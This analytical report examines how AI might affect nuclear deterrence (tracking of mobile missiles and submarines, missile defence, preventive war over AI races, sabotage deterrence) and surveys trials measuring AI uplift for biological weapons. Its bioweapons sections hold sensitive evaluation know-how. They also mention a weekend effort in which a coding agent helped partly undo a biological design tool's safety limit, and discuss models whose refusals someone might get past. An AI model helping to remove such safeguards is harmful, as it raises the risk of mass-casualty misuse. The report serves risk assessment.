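Radar satellites used to be too expensive to use for tracking mobile missiles. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 US government estimate that 21 of them would cost $33–46 billion to build and could image a given area only 20% to 40% of the time. Raising that to 75% would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT thesis, MacDonald simulated attacks on mobile missiles and found that tracking them would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars.

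The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each, but each surveys about a hundredth of the area that a satellite of the 2007 design would have covered. Matching one satellite of that design would take about a hundred of them and cost $0.5–1 billion, so the price per unit of area has fallen by half at most. Thousands of small satellites could still provide continuous coverage if a government were willing to pay for them.

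AI would contribute mainly by recognising launchers in satellite images. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* argues that combining radar with optical images makes weather, darkness and camouflage much less useful for hiding. That is probably true for launchers with a recognisable exterior. In the 1980s, however, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose vehicle looked identical from outside to an ordinary articulated lorry, so a sharper image would not identify it as a launcher.

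Even a good classifier would produce many false targets if ordinary lorries far outnumbered disguised launchers. Suppose 100 launchers drive among 300,000 similar lorries, and AI wrongly flags 1% of the lorries. The attacker would have 3,000 false targets, more than all the nuclear warheads the United States has deployed. An error rate of 0.1% would leave 300, which an attacker with a large arsenal could strike.

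Defenders can also add decoys, jam the radar, or broadcast fake radio traffic written by AI. They have no reason to reveal all these measures in peacetime, so an attacker can't test its software against all of them. MacDonald concluded that cheap countermeasures would probably keep radar satellites from seriously threatening mobile missiles. His cost figures are out of date, but countermeasures have improved since then.

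### Missile submarines

Navies hunt submarines mainly by sound, because radar does not penetrate seawater and light does not travel far in it. Submarines have become very quiet, and *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports that the detection ranges of listening sonar seem to be shrinking despite better signal processing, and that submarines occasionally collide because neither crew hears the other. Software can't fully compensate, because a sonar sensitive enough to catch fainter signals also produces more false alarms. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that ocean warming is also reducing acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas studied.

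*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) assesses AI's effect most directly. Sanchez found that, of the technologies in the debate, only AI analysis of passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is much more worried. He imagines a state with a large AI lead combining radar satellites that detect a submarine's wake, laser satellites that can detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones that follow whatever the satellites find. But Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of only 10 to 20 centimetres, which radar might detect only if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable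 waves.

A single sighting also loses its value quickly. After an hour at 5 knots, a submarine could be anywhere in an area of about 270 square kilometres, and after six hours in one of about 9,700. The drones would have to reach every submarine at sea soon after it was sighted, follow it for weeks, and report back through water that carries signals badly.

In August 2025 a Chinese engineering team described an AI system that, in simulation, cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5% (Chen, *AI could cut submarines' survival chance*). *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the simulation assumed several layers of linked sensors were already in place around the target. That might be possible in a strait or close to China's coast, but not across an ocean.

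China is trying to build such a network. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, describes plans to use AI to link seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, but says the system is still at the research and prototype stage. He thinks the difficulty of communicating underwater makes a fully transparent ocean unlikely. Erickson (2026) finds that China's submarine hunting is improving near home but remains much weaker beyond the island chain running from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines.

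Some researchers disagree. Stupples, in *AI, drone ships, new sensors could leave submarines few places to hide*, argues that the ocean is already becoming transparent to machines, and Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, warn that missile submarines may become unable to avoid detection. Sanchez's view seems better supported for the next ten years, at least for submarines in the open ocean. Nobody can rule out a new kind of sensor over several decades.

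The danger is greater for China and Russia than for the United States. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Chinese and Russian ones are easier to detect, so they stay in bastions, which are home waters protected by ships, aircraft and mines. Stefanick expects AI and underwater drones to help the defenders of these bastions more than the attackers, because sensors are easier to install and maintain near home. He expects all three countries to keep some retaliatory force at sea for at least 20 years.

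A conventional war could put missile submarines at risk much sooner, and without any breakthrough. If American forces hunted Chinese attack submarines in the same waters as Chinese missile submarines, they might sink one of the missile submarines by mistake. Chinese leaders could interpret this as the start of a disarming strike.

### Missile defence

A first strike would be more tempting if the attacker could stop the few missiles that survived it. If 10 of a rival's 100 missiles survive and the attacker's defence stops 90% of them, one gets through. The same defence would let 10 through if the rival launched all 100, so rivals may see a missile shield as part of a plan to strike first.

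The current dispute is about Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile defence programme. Its most contested part is a fleet of satellites that would ram enemy missiles while their engines are still burning. This phase lasts a few minutes, and *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) shows that its length largely determines how many satellites the system needs. The satellites also fall out of orbit, so the government has to keep buying replacements.

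Pimpale argues that AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. If a missile costs \$1 million and an interceptor costs \$10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI-assisted design and manufacturing cut the interceptor's price to \$100,000, building more interceptors would make sense. This comparison leaves out orbital motion, which puts most satellites over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. CSIS's *What Can 24 Satellites Do for U.S. Missile Defense?* estimates that covering even North Korea continuously would take hundreds or thousands of satellites.

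Suppose it takes 1,000 satellites to keep one interceptor within reach of a launch site. Stopping ten missiles launched together from that site would take about 10,000 satellites. Even at \$100,000 a satellite, the defence would cost \$100 million for each \$1 million missile. The ratio is lower if the enemy launches from all over a large country, because more of the satellites are then within reach of a launch site.

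The tenfold price cut is also uncertain. In Pimpale's figures for two American rocket companies, research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Even if AI made all of that free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three, so a tenfold cut would also require much cheaper production and components. Pimpale thinks AI could achieve this, because much of a component's price covers design and testing, and because military products carry heavy paperwork and security costs.

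### Attacks on command links

An attacker can prevent retaliation without destroying weapons if it stops the launch order from reaching them. AI could help by finding software flaws or by profiling and manipulating the people who run nuclear forces, a risk raised in interviews for NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. But even Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to hack command systems outright, and expects it to confuse or delay them instead.

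A cyberattack is a poor basis for a first strike because the attacker can't rehearse it on the real system, and the defender may repair the flaw it exploits at any time without knowing the flaw was there. If the cyberattack fails, the attacker faces nuclear retaliation. The defender can also arrange in advance for submarine commanders to act if they lose contact with the government.

Secret intrusions may still make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues describe a confrontation in which one state has compromised the other's systems without the other knowing. Both then expect to do well in a war, so neither backs down.

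New satellites help the defender by making its communications harder to disrupt. Military communications have depended on a few large satellites that an enemy could destroy early in a war. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that if there were 30,000 small satellites, about two dozen would be well above the horizon from any point on Earth. An attacker would have to destroy thousands of them to cut off a submarine or a mobile command post.

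### Drone swarms

Drones already threaten some nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to damage strategic bombers at air bases deep inside Russia. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear weapons and command centres very quickly, and so endanger the ability to retaliate.

Parked aircraft are the easiest target. Small drones can't break open a missile silo, and they would have to find mobile launchers before hitting them. Underwater drones face the endurance and communication problems described above, though they are getting bigger. Horowitz reports that China is testing two designs about 40 metres long with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres.

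The Ukrainian attack shows that drones can damage part of a nuclear force without provoking nuclear retaliation. Russia kept its silos, submarines and mobile missiles, so it had no need to respond quickly. A country that relied mainly on aircraft might have reacted differently.

### The AI race as a motive for war

Even if every nuclear force stayed secure, a state might go to war to stop a rival from building much more powerful AI. The usual alternative to war is a deal, and here the leading state could promise to share the benefits of its AI and not to use it for domination. But if its lead became decisive, nothing would force it to keep the promise. The political scientist James Fearon described this kind of commitment problem in 1995 as one reason rational states fight even though war is destructive.

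A simple condition shows when the lagging state would attack. Let $s$ be the chance that the rival gains a decisive lead if left alone, $v$ the chance that an attack prevents this, and $e$ the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. Let $C_{\text{lead}}$ be how bad the rival's dominance would be and $C_{\text{war}}$ how bad nuclear war would be. Attacking looks worthwhile if

$$s\,v\,C_{\text{lead}} > e\,C_{\text{war}}$$

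If $s$ is 20% and $v$ is 50%, and the state considers domination as bad as nuclear war, it would accept up to a 10% risk of nuclear war. If it considers domination a tenth as bad, it would accept only 1%.

In this calculation, secure nuclear forces reduce the danger in two ways. They raise $e$, because the victim of an attack can retaliate. They also lower $C_{\text{lead}}$, because a state that can still destroy its rival's cities can punish a broken promise. The commitment problem is therefore severe only if AI can overcome nuclear deterrence, or if leaders believe it can.

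Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop an AI programme, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so an AI race could also make a crisis there more dangerous.

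Preventive attacks on strong opponents seem to have been rare. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. An AI programme is also a less obvious threat than a bomb, although that may be changing, as Donald Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins.

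### The triple risk of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue against racing to superintelligence because the race could lead to preventive war, the United States could lose it, and everyone could lose control of the resulting AI. They argue that China doesn't yet seem determined to win such a race, so an American rush could create the competitor it is meant to beat. They recommend that the United States work on AI safety both alone and with China.

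*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives a model in which the third danger doesn't restrain states the way the fear of mutual destruction does with nuclear weapons. If a catastrophe would hurt both states equally whoever caused it, the harm lowers the payoffs for going first and going second by the same amount. It therefore cancels out when a state compares the two, which leaves only the prize for winning.

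The result depends on the rival racing whatever the first state does. If one state's restraint makes the other slow down, the total chance of catastrophe falls, and the harm from catastrophe no longer cancels out of the state's decision. Tan contrasts his model with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to race. In the RAND model, cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of coming first. This makes early agreements more valuable than late ones. Tan's model concerns the decision to deploy AI, so it helps explain why a race might continue but not how likely the race is to end in war.

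### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state would hold back from racing ahead because it would expect its rivals to spy on its project, then disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks, and if necessary attack its data centres. The paper suggests making the threat safer by spelling out the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres away from cities.

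Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the proposal would not meet the conditions for deterrence without changes. Nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear threshold, since nobody can mistake a nuclear attack for routine activity, but AI projects have no such threshold. A training run for a dangerous system may look like any other, and governments may disagree about which capability is too dangerous. The developer may also have copies of its model elsewhere.

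Timing makes this worse. Pimpale notes that sabotage works only if it comes early, because once the rival has a large lead, it already has the AI it needs. But the evidence of a threat is weakest early on. A state that waits for proof may therefore act too late, while acting sooner risks attacking a harmless project.

The proposal could lower the risk of war if the threat of sabotage alone slowed the AI race or led both sides to accept inspections. It would raise the risk if states carried out the threat often. Covert cyberattacks would probably not start a war between nuclear powers, but missile strikes on data centres in the United States or China easily could.

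### Reasons to expect deterrence to hold

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy argued that AI can't give any country total dominance while its rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome simple countermeasures such as hiding and decoys. Others expect spies to copy any AI breakthrough before it gives its owner a lasting lead.

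Large numbers of satellites, interceptors and underwater drones take years to build, and rivals would notice. They could respond with more missiles, better hiding places or a treaty, though they would also have time to become afraid. The usual reply is that rivals would only be buying time. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a state without a comparable AI industry can't improve its defences fast enough, so its deterrent will eventually fail, and that may be right in the long run.

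AI might also help states verify agreements. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a contest between technologies that hide a secret nuclear programme and those that detect one. When the two are equally strong, a secret programme has a 50% chance of being discovered, so AI makes cheating harder only if it helps inspectors more than it helps cheats. However, satellites that can count mobile missiles under a treaty can also help target them. States could reduce this problem by sharing counts without live locations.

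### When these effects enter the yearly rate

Some of these effects exist already, while others would appear only if one state came close to building transformative AI.

| Effect | When it matters | Where to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to bombers and bases from drones | Now | Crises |
| Larger arsenals and faster launch procedures out of fear of a first strike | Now, and growing | False warnings |
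| Accidental attacks on missile submarines in a conventional war | Now, if such a war begins | Crises |
| Reliable tracking of most mobile missiles | Possibly in the 2030s | Planned first strike |
| Exposure of submarines in the open ocean, or a near-perfect missile shield | Near the transition, if at all | Planned first strike |
| Preventive war over AI | Near the transition | A separate term |

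For 2026, a multiplier of 1 for planned first strikes seems right, since no state appears close to being able to disarm a major rival. For the 2030s before the transition, 1 to 2 seems reasonable. No survey separates planned strikes from other deliberate use, but if planned strikes make up 0.02 percentage points of the experts' 0.19% baseline, a multiplier of 2 adds only another 0.02 points a year.

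Preventive war over AI has a baseline of zero, so its risk has to be added as a separate term. Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given year that the United States or China believes the other is about to gain a decisive lead, a 5% chance that it then attacks, and a 5% chance that the attack leads to a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people. This adds 0.025 percentage points to the annual rate. If the chance of such a belief rises to 50% just before the transition, the increase is 0.125 percentage points, about two-thirds of the experts' baseline. All these inputs are guesses, and the chance of attack is the least certain.

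This term depends on how far AI has progressed rather than on the date. If everyone develops AI more slowly and the transition comes five years later, the dangerous period also starts five years later and need not last any longer. But if one country is about to make the transition and delays the final launch for two years while its rivals watch, the higher rate applies for both years. On the figures above, that would add about 0.25 points of risk, unless the country could convince its rivals that the pause was real.

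## Measuring how far AI helps people make biological weapons

It is easier to test AI's effect on bioweapons than its effect on a nuclear crisis. Researchers can give one group of people AI and another only the internet, set both the same task, and compare how they do. If a share $p_0$ of people succeed with the internet and a share $p_1$ succeed once they also have AI, the uplift is

$$U = \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

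An attacker has to get through four stages: planning, acquiring materials and equipment, laboratory work, and release. The chance of completing all four is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones, so the overall uplift is also a product:

$$U = u_{\text{plan}} \times u_{\text{acquire}} \times u_{\text{lab}} \times u_{\text{release}}$$

Most trials measure only one of these factors. If AI tripled the chance of success at the planning stage and changed nothing else, it would triple the overall chance, but someone who started with a one in a million chance would still have only three in a million. Uplift also can't exceed $1/p_0$, so a state with an 80% chance of making a known weapon without AI can gain at most a factor of 1.25.

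AI might help three groups make biological weapons: novices, trained biologists, and organisations or states with their own laboratories. Most of the evidence is about novices.

| | Planning | Acquisition | Laboratory work | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Several trials | Experts graded written plans | One large trial and one pilot | Experts graded written plans |
| Trained biologists | A few small trials | Experts graded written answers | No known trial | Experts graded written answers |
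| Groups and states with laboratories | Developers' judgements | No known trial | No known trial | No known trial |

### What the models know

The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of hard questions about experiments that have gone wrong in virology laboratories. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the best model tested scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. That model was OpenAI's o3, from spring 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 beat 94% of the virologists.

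A test like this measures how well a model answers questions written by experts, who use the right technical terms and include the details that matter. A novice with a failed experiment may not know which details to include, and may not recognise a wrong answer.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices this kind of question in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The study, by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, used eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with AI or without. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

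The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this seems to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which makes $U$ about 3.5.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat experts on two of the three other task sets that had expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

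AI made no clear difference on one task set, where novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. This is probably because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. The result suggests that much of the uplift on other tasks came from finding and understanding the right source, so the measured uplift depends on how good the resources people have without AI are.

Novices with AI were also badly overconfident. When they said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, such overconfidence could waste weeks of work.

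### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of practical work, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The AI group had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

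Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. Three core tasks together represented building a virus from its genetic sequence, and participants worked with a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. The assessors did not know who had used AI. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, published the success rates for each task.

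| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row was the main outcome, and the groups barely differed on it. Four people achieved it with AI and five without (P = 0.759). The AI group made more partial progress. More of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated an uplift of 1.42 on a typical task (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

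An earlier, much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a similar result. About ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a useful protein. Those with AI did somewhat better than those with only the internet, but in a group that small the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results of the Active Site trial, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

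| | With AI | Internet only | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% | 2 |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts of how many novices would succeed, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI, and that forecast was closer than the other groups'.

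After seeing the results, forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Most either slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused epidemic or left them unchanged.

### Why the laboratory results were so much weaker

Some laboratory work depends on **tacit skill**, which people pick up by doing the work or watching someone else, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a task the organisers had expected to be hard because it requires tacit skill. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak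 defence.

**Wrong advice.** A later analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than it first appeared. It looked at how participants chose materials and a method for the DNA task, a step that involved no lab work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but many of them had ordered right and wrong ones together and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into their last attempt with a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the practical part was therefore up to 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count.

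This matters for forecasting because better models can correct bad advice more easily than they can make up for poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and cope much better with badly written questions. If all 60 people in the AI group who got as far as ordering materials had received correct advice, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the whole AI group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group, an uplift of about 1.8 on that task. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who made the right choice despite poor advice were presumably more able than the rest.

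**Participants may have used the models poorly.** In the Active Site trial, two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of an experiment that was going wrong might have been the most useful thing to show a model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models working alone often beat novices who had help from the same kind of models. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI help scored 25%. People may get better at using the models with practice, though in the Active Site trial those who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells than those who used it less.

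Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The trial is good evidence against a very large average uplift in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a doubling.

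Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to METR, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The study of computer-based tasks used models from roughly the same period, so the models' age doesn't explain why the two results differ, but it does limit how well either result applies to late 2026.

The average may also be the wrong thing to measure. If success at each core task had been independent of success at the others, only about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet-only group would have completed all three. The actual figures were several times higher, partly because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, but probably also because success was concentrated in a few capable people. A rare attacker who makes any progress is likely to resemble them more than the average participant, and the trial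 had only nine such people, too few to show how much AI helped them.

### Grading written plans

In several studies, novices planned an attack and experts graded the plans. This method covers all four stages, but only on paper. In a RAND trial with models from summer 2023, 15 small teams planned biological attacks with or without AI, and the quality of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups.

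*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by Amazon, in which 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Of the 139 who planned biological attacks, 49 used an unreleased AI model from the start. The other 90 started with only a search engine, and half of them later revised their plans with the model. Scientists and security specialists then graded each plan without knowing whether AI had contributed.

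The graders found no material uplift in biology, where the results were the least concerning of the four fields. They rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of AI-assisted biological plans, compared with 69% of chemical ones. They thought the biological plans very unlikely to work. Their lowest average estimate of the chance of mass casualties was 2.6%.

But a finding of "no material uplift" doesn't rule out a modest benefit. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and at least a tenth of the full scale, for both new and revised plans. The average grade is also an imperfect measure of success, because a planner who gets most steps right but one crucial step wrong will still fail in reality.

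In November 2026 the AI company Reflection reported a trial of its Beam model. Novices had five hours to write a plan using either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither gives novices material help. The sample was small, with one large outlier. Because the trial compared two AI models, it is better evidence of whether releasing Beam adds to the danger than of how much either model helps beyond what is already on the internet.

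These results are consistent with the large uplift that Zhang and colleagues found. A novice with AI can answer three times as many questions correctly and still be unable to write a complete plan free of serious errors, because a plan needs a long series of correct answers.

### Does uplift to experts matter more?

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to test. Trained biologists know what to ask and can spot bad answers, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. If governments wait for a trial to show that novices can make a weapon, experts may by then have had dangerous help for years. Past attackers were often trained. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the FBI concluded that a senior government scientist sent the lethal anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States.

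The main reply is that novices far outnumber biologists. The United States has perhaps 300 million people without a biology doctorate and 200,000 with one, a ratio of 1,500 to one. If people in both groups are equally likely to want to kill on a large scale, novices are the larger danger unless a biologist is more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed.

A novice's chance of completing every stage alone may be close to zero, in which case even a tenfold increase would add almost nothing to the risk. AI could also help people who already have some training, since Aum Shinrikyo had members with science degrees and still failed to kill anyone with its biological weapons. The most important group may be people with a first degree in biology who can already work in a laboratory but lack one or two specialised skills. There are many more people with first degrees than with PhDs, and no trial has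 studied this group in the laboratory.

The evidence on experts comes from written tasks. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. AI raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the biologists' larger gain fits the view that experts benefit more.

Newer models seem to help experts more. Anthropic ran two trials for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. PhD-level biologists with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. In an earlier trial, Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled experts' scores. But the assessors did not consider even the best plans in the 2026 trials fully workable.

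These are ratios of marks, so they can't go straight into the formula for $U$. If a plan needs a mark of 90% to work, raising the average from 37% to 64% might add no successes or a great many, depending on how widely the marks vary.

### Groups and states with laboratories

A trial can't recruit a state weapons programme, so the nearest thing to evidence is what such users do with commercial models. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support bioweapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder counts five cases (*Anthropic report*, 2026), and Leong reports that they included state-backed research groups (*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, 2026).

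The cases show that trained people with institutional backing see some value in these models. They don't show that anyone was building a weapon, since a lot of legitimate research on dangerous pathogens would look the same. They also don't show how much further the scientists got with Claude than they would have without it.

The ceiling of $1/p_0$ matters most for this group. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme decades before modern AI. For a state that has competent scientists and wants a known weapon, AI mainly saves time and money, or lets it do the work with fewer people who might leak it. Smaller states and well-funded groups start with a lower chance of success, so they have more to gain. For weapons that nobody has yet made, $p_0$ may be low even for a large state, which would make the possible uplift much greater.

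### Biological design tools and coding agents

Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins or genomes. The best-known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biosecurity researchers used to distinguish the effect of chatbots, which would make existing knowledge accessible to more people, from that of design tools, which would let experts make biological agents more harmful than natural ones.

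Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software over many steps, are eroding that distinction. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, describe three ways this could happen:

- **Running the tools.** Agents can already carry out some design work with these tools on their own. This helps people who could not have used the tools before, and lets experts try far more designs.
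- **Changing them.** Some developers limit what their tools can do in dangerous areas. Righetti and colleagues showed that an AI engineer with no biology background could partly undo one such limit over a weekend with an agent's help, though they think the actual risk was low because better tools were already public.
- **Building new ones.** Three graduate students at MIT took four months to build an open tool as accurate as the latest AlphaFold. Agents could shorten that, and could help someone build a tool for a narrow harmful purpose.

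Data is probably the limit on the third. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about \$1 million to train in 2021 and might cost \$50,000 on current hardware. The protein data it was trained on took decades to collect and cost about \$12 billion. If dangerous capabilities need data on that scale, better programming won't provide them. Righetti and colleagues think data may well be a strong constraint, but they are unsure, because some narrow tasks might need very little and because agents could help gather results now scattered across many papers.

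Designs also have to work outside the computer. An AI agent that produces a thousand candidate designs only helps a group that can make and test them, so for now design tools probably raise the danger from well-equipped groups much more than from individuals. Automated laboratories could narrow that difference.

Researchers can at least measure how good the AI agents are. *ABC-Bench* (2026) compares them with biologists who have PhDs or similar industry experience and who had up to five hours for each computer task. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices averaged 78% with AI and 17% without it on an earlier version of one of the *ABC-Bench* coding tasks. Some models refused most or all of the questions, so their scores don't reliably measure what they could do for someone who got past the refusals.

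### What developers report about their strongest models

Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds. A model at CB-1 can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. A model at CB-2 could do the work of the rare experts needed to make new ones, or substantially speed up those experts' work.

In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 but below CB-2. It said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic classified Mythos 5.1 the same way, again with some uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, gives that model the same classification and says it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

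Anthropic's newest model, released in November, comes in two versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. How far the model actually helps someone make biological weapons therefore depends on which version they can get.

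Other developers began reaching similar conclusions in 2025. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, though it had no firm proof that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction.

These classifications are hard to compare with Amazon's finding of no material uplift. The companies tested different models, and a company may treat a model as dangerous only because it can't rule the danger out. The thresholds also don't measure how large the uplift is. CB-1 is compatible with either a twofold or a twentyfold uplift for people with basic training. Developers have good reasons to withhold much of the detail, but outsiders then have to take the classifications largely on trust.

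### Working values for uplift

Multiplying the uplift of 3.5 on computer tasks by the 1.3 that Hong and colleagues' pooled model gives for the three core laboratory tasks does not reliably estimate how much AI raises a novice's chance of success. The product, 4.6, counts some of the benefit of better planning twice, because participants in the laboratory trial had to find their own methods. The computer tasks were also separate questions, and answering more of them correctly need not raise the chance of a complete, correct plan by the same factor.

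| Group | Range for $U$ with late-2026 models | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1 to 5 | Laboratory trial from 2025, raised for better advice from newer models |
| Trained biologists | 1 to 3 | Written trials only |
| States, known weapons | 1 to 1.25 | Ceiling, if success without AI is about 80% |
| States and skilled groups, new weapons | Unknown | Developers' judgements |

These ranges apply to people who get the models' full help. They are wider than any confidence interval from the trials because the models have changed so much since then. For novices, a central value of about 2 seems reasonable. That is higher than the 2025 laboratory trial suggests, but Rodriguez and colleagues give a specific reason to expect newer models to do better. The range for biologists is mostly guesswork.

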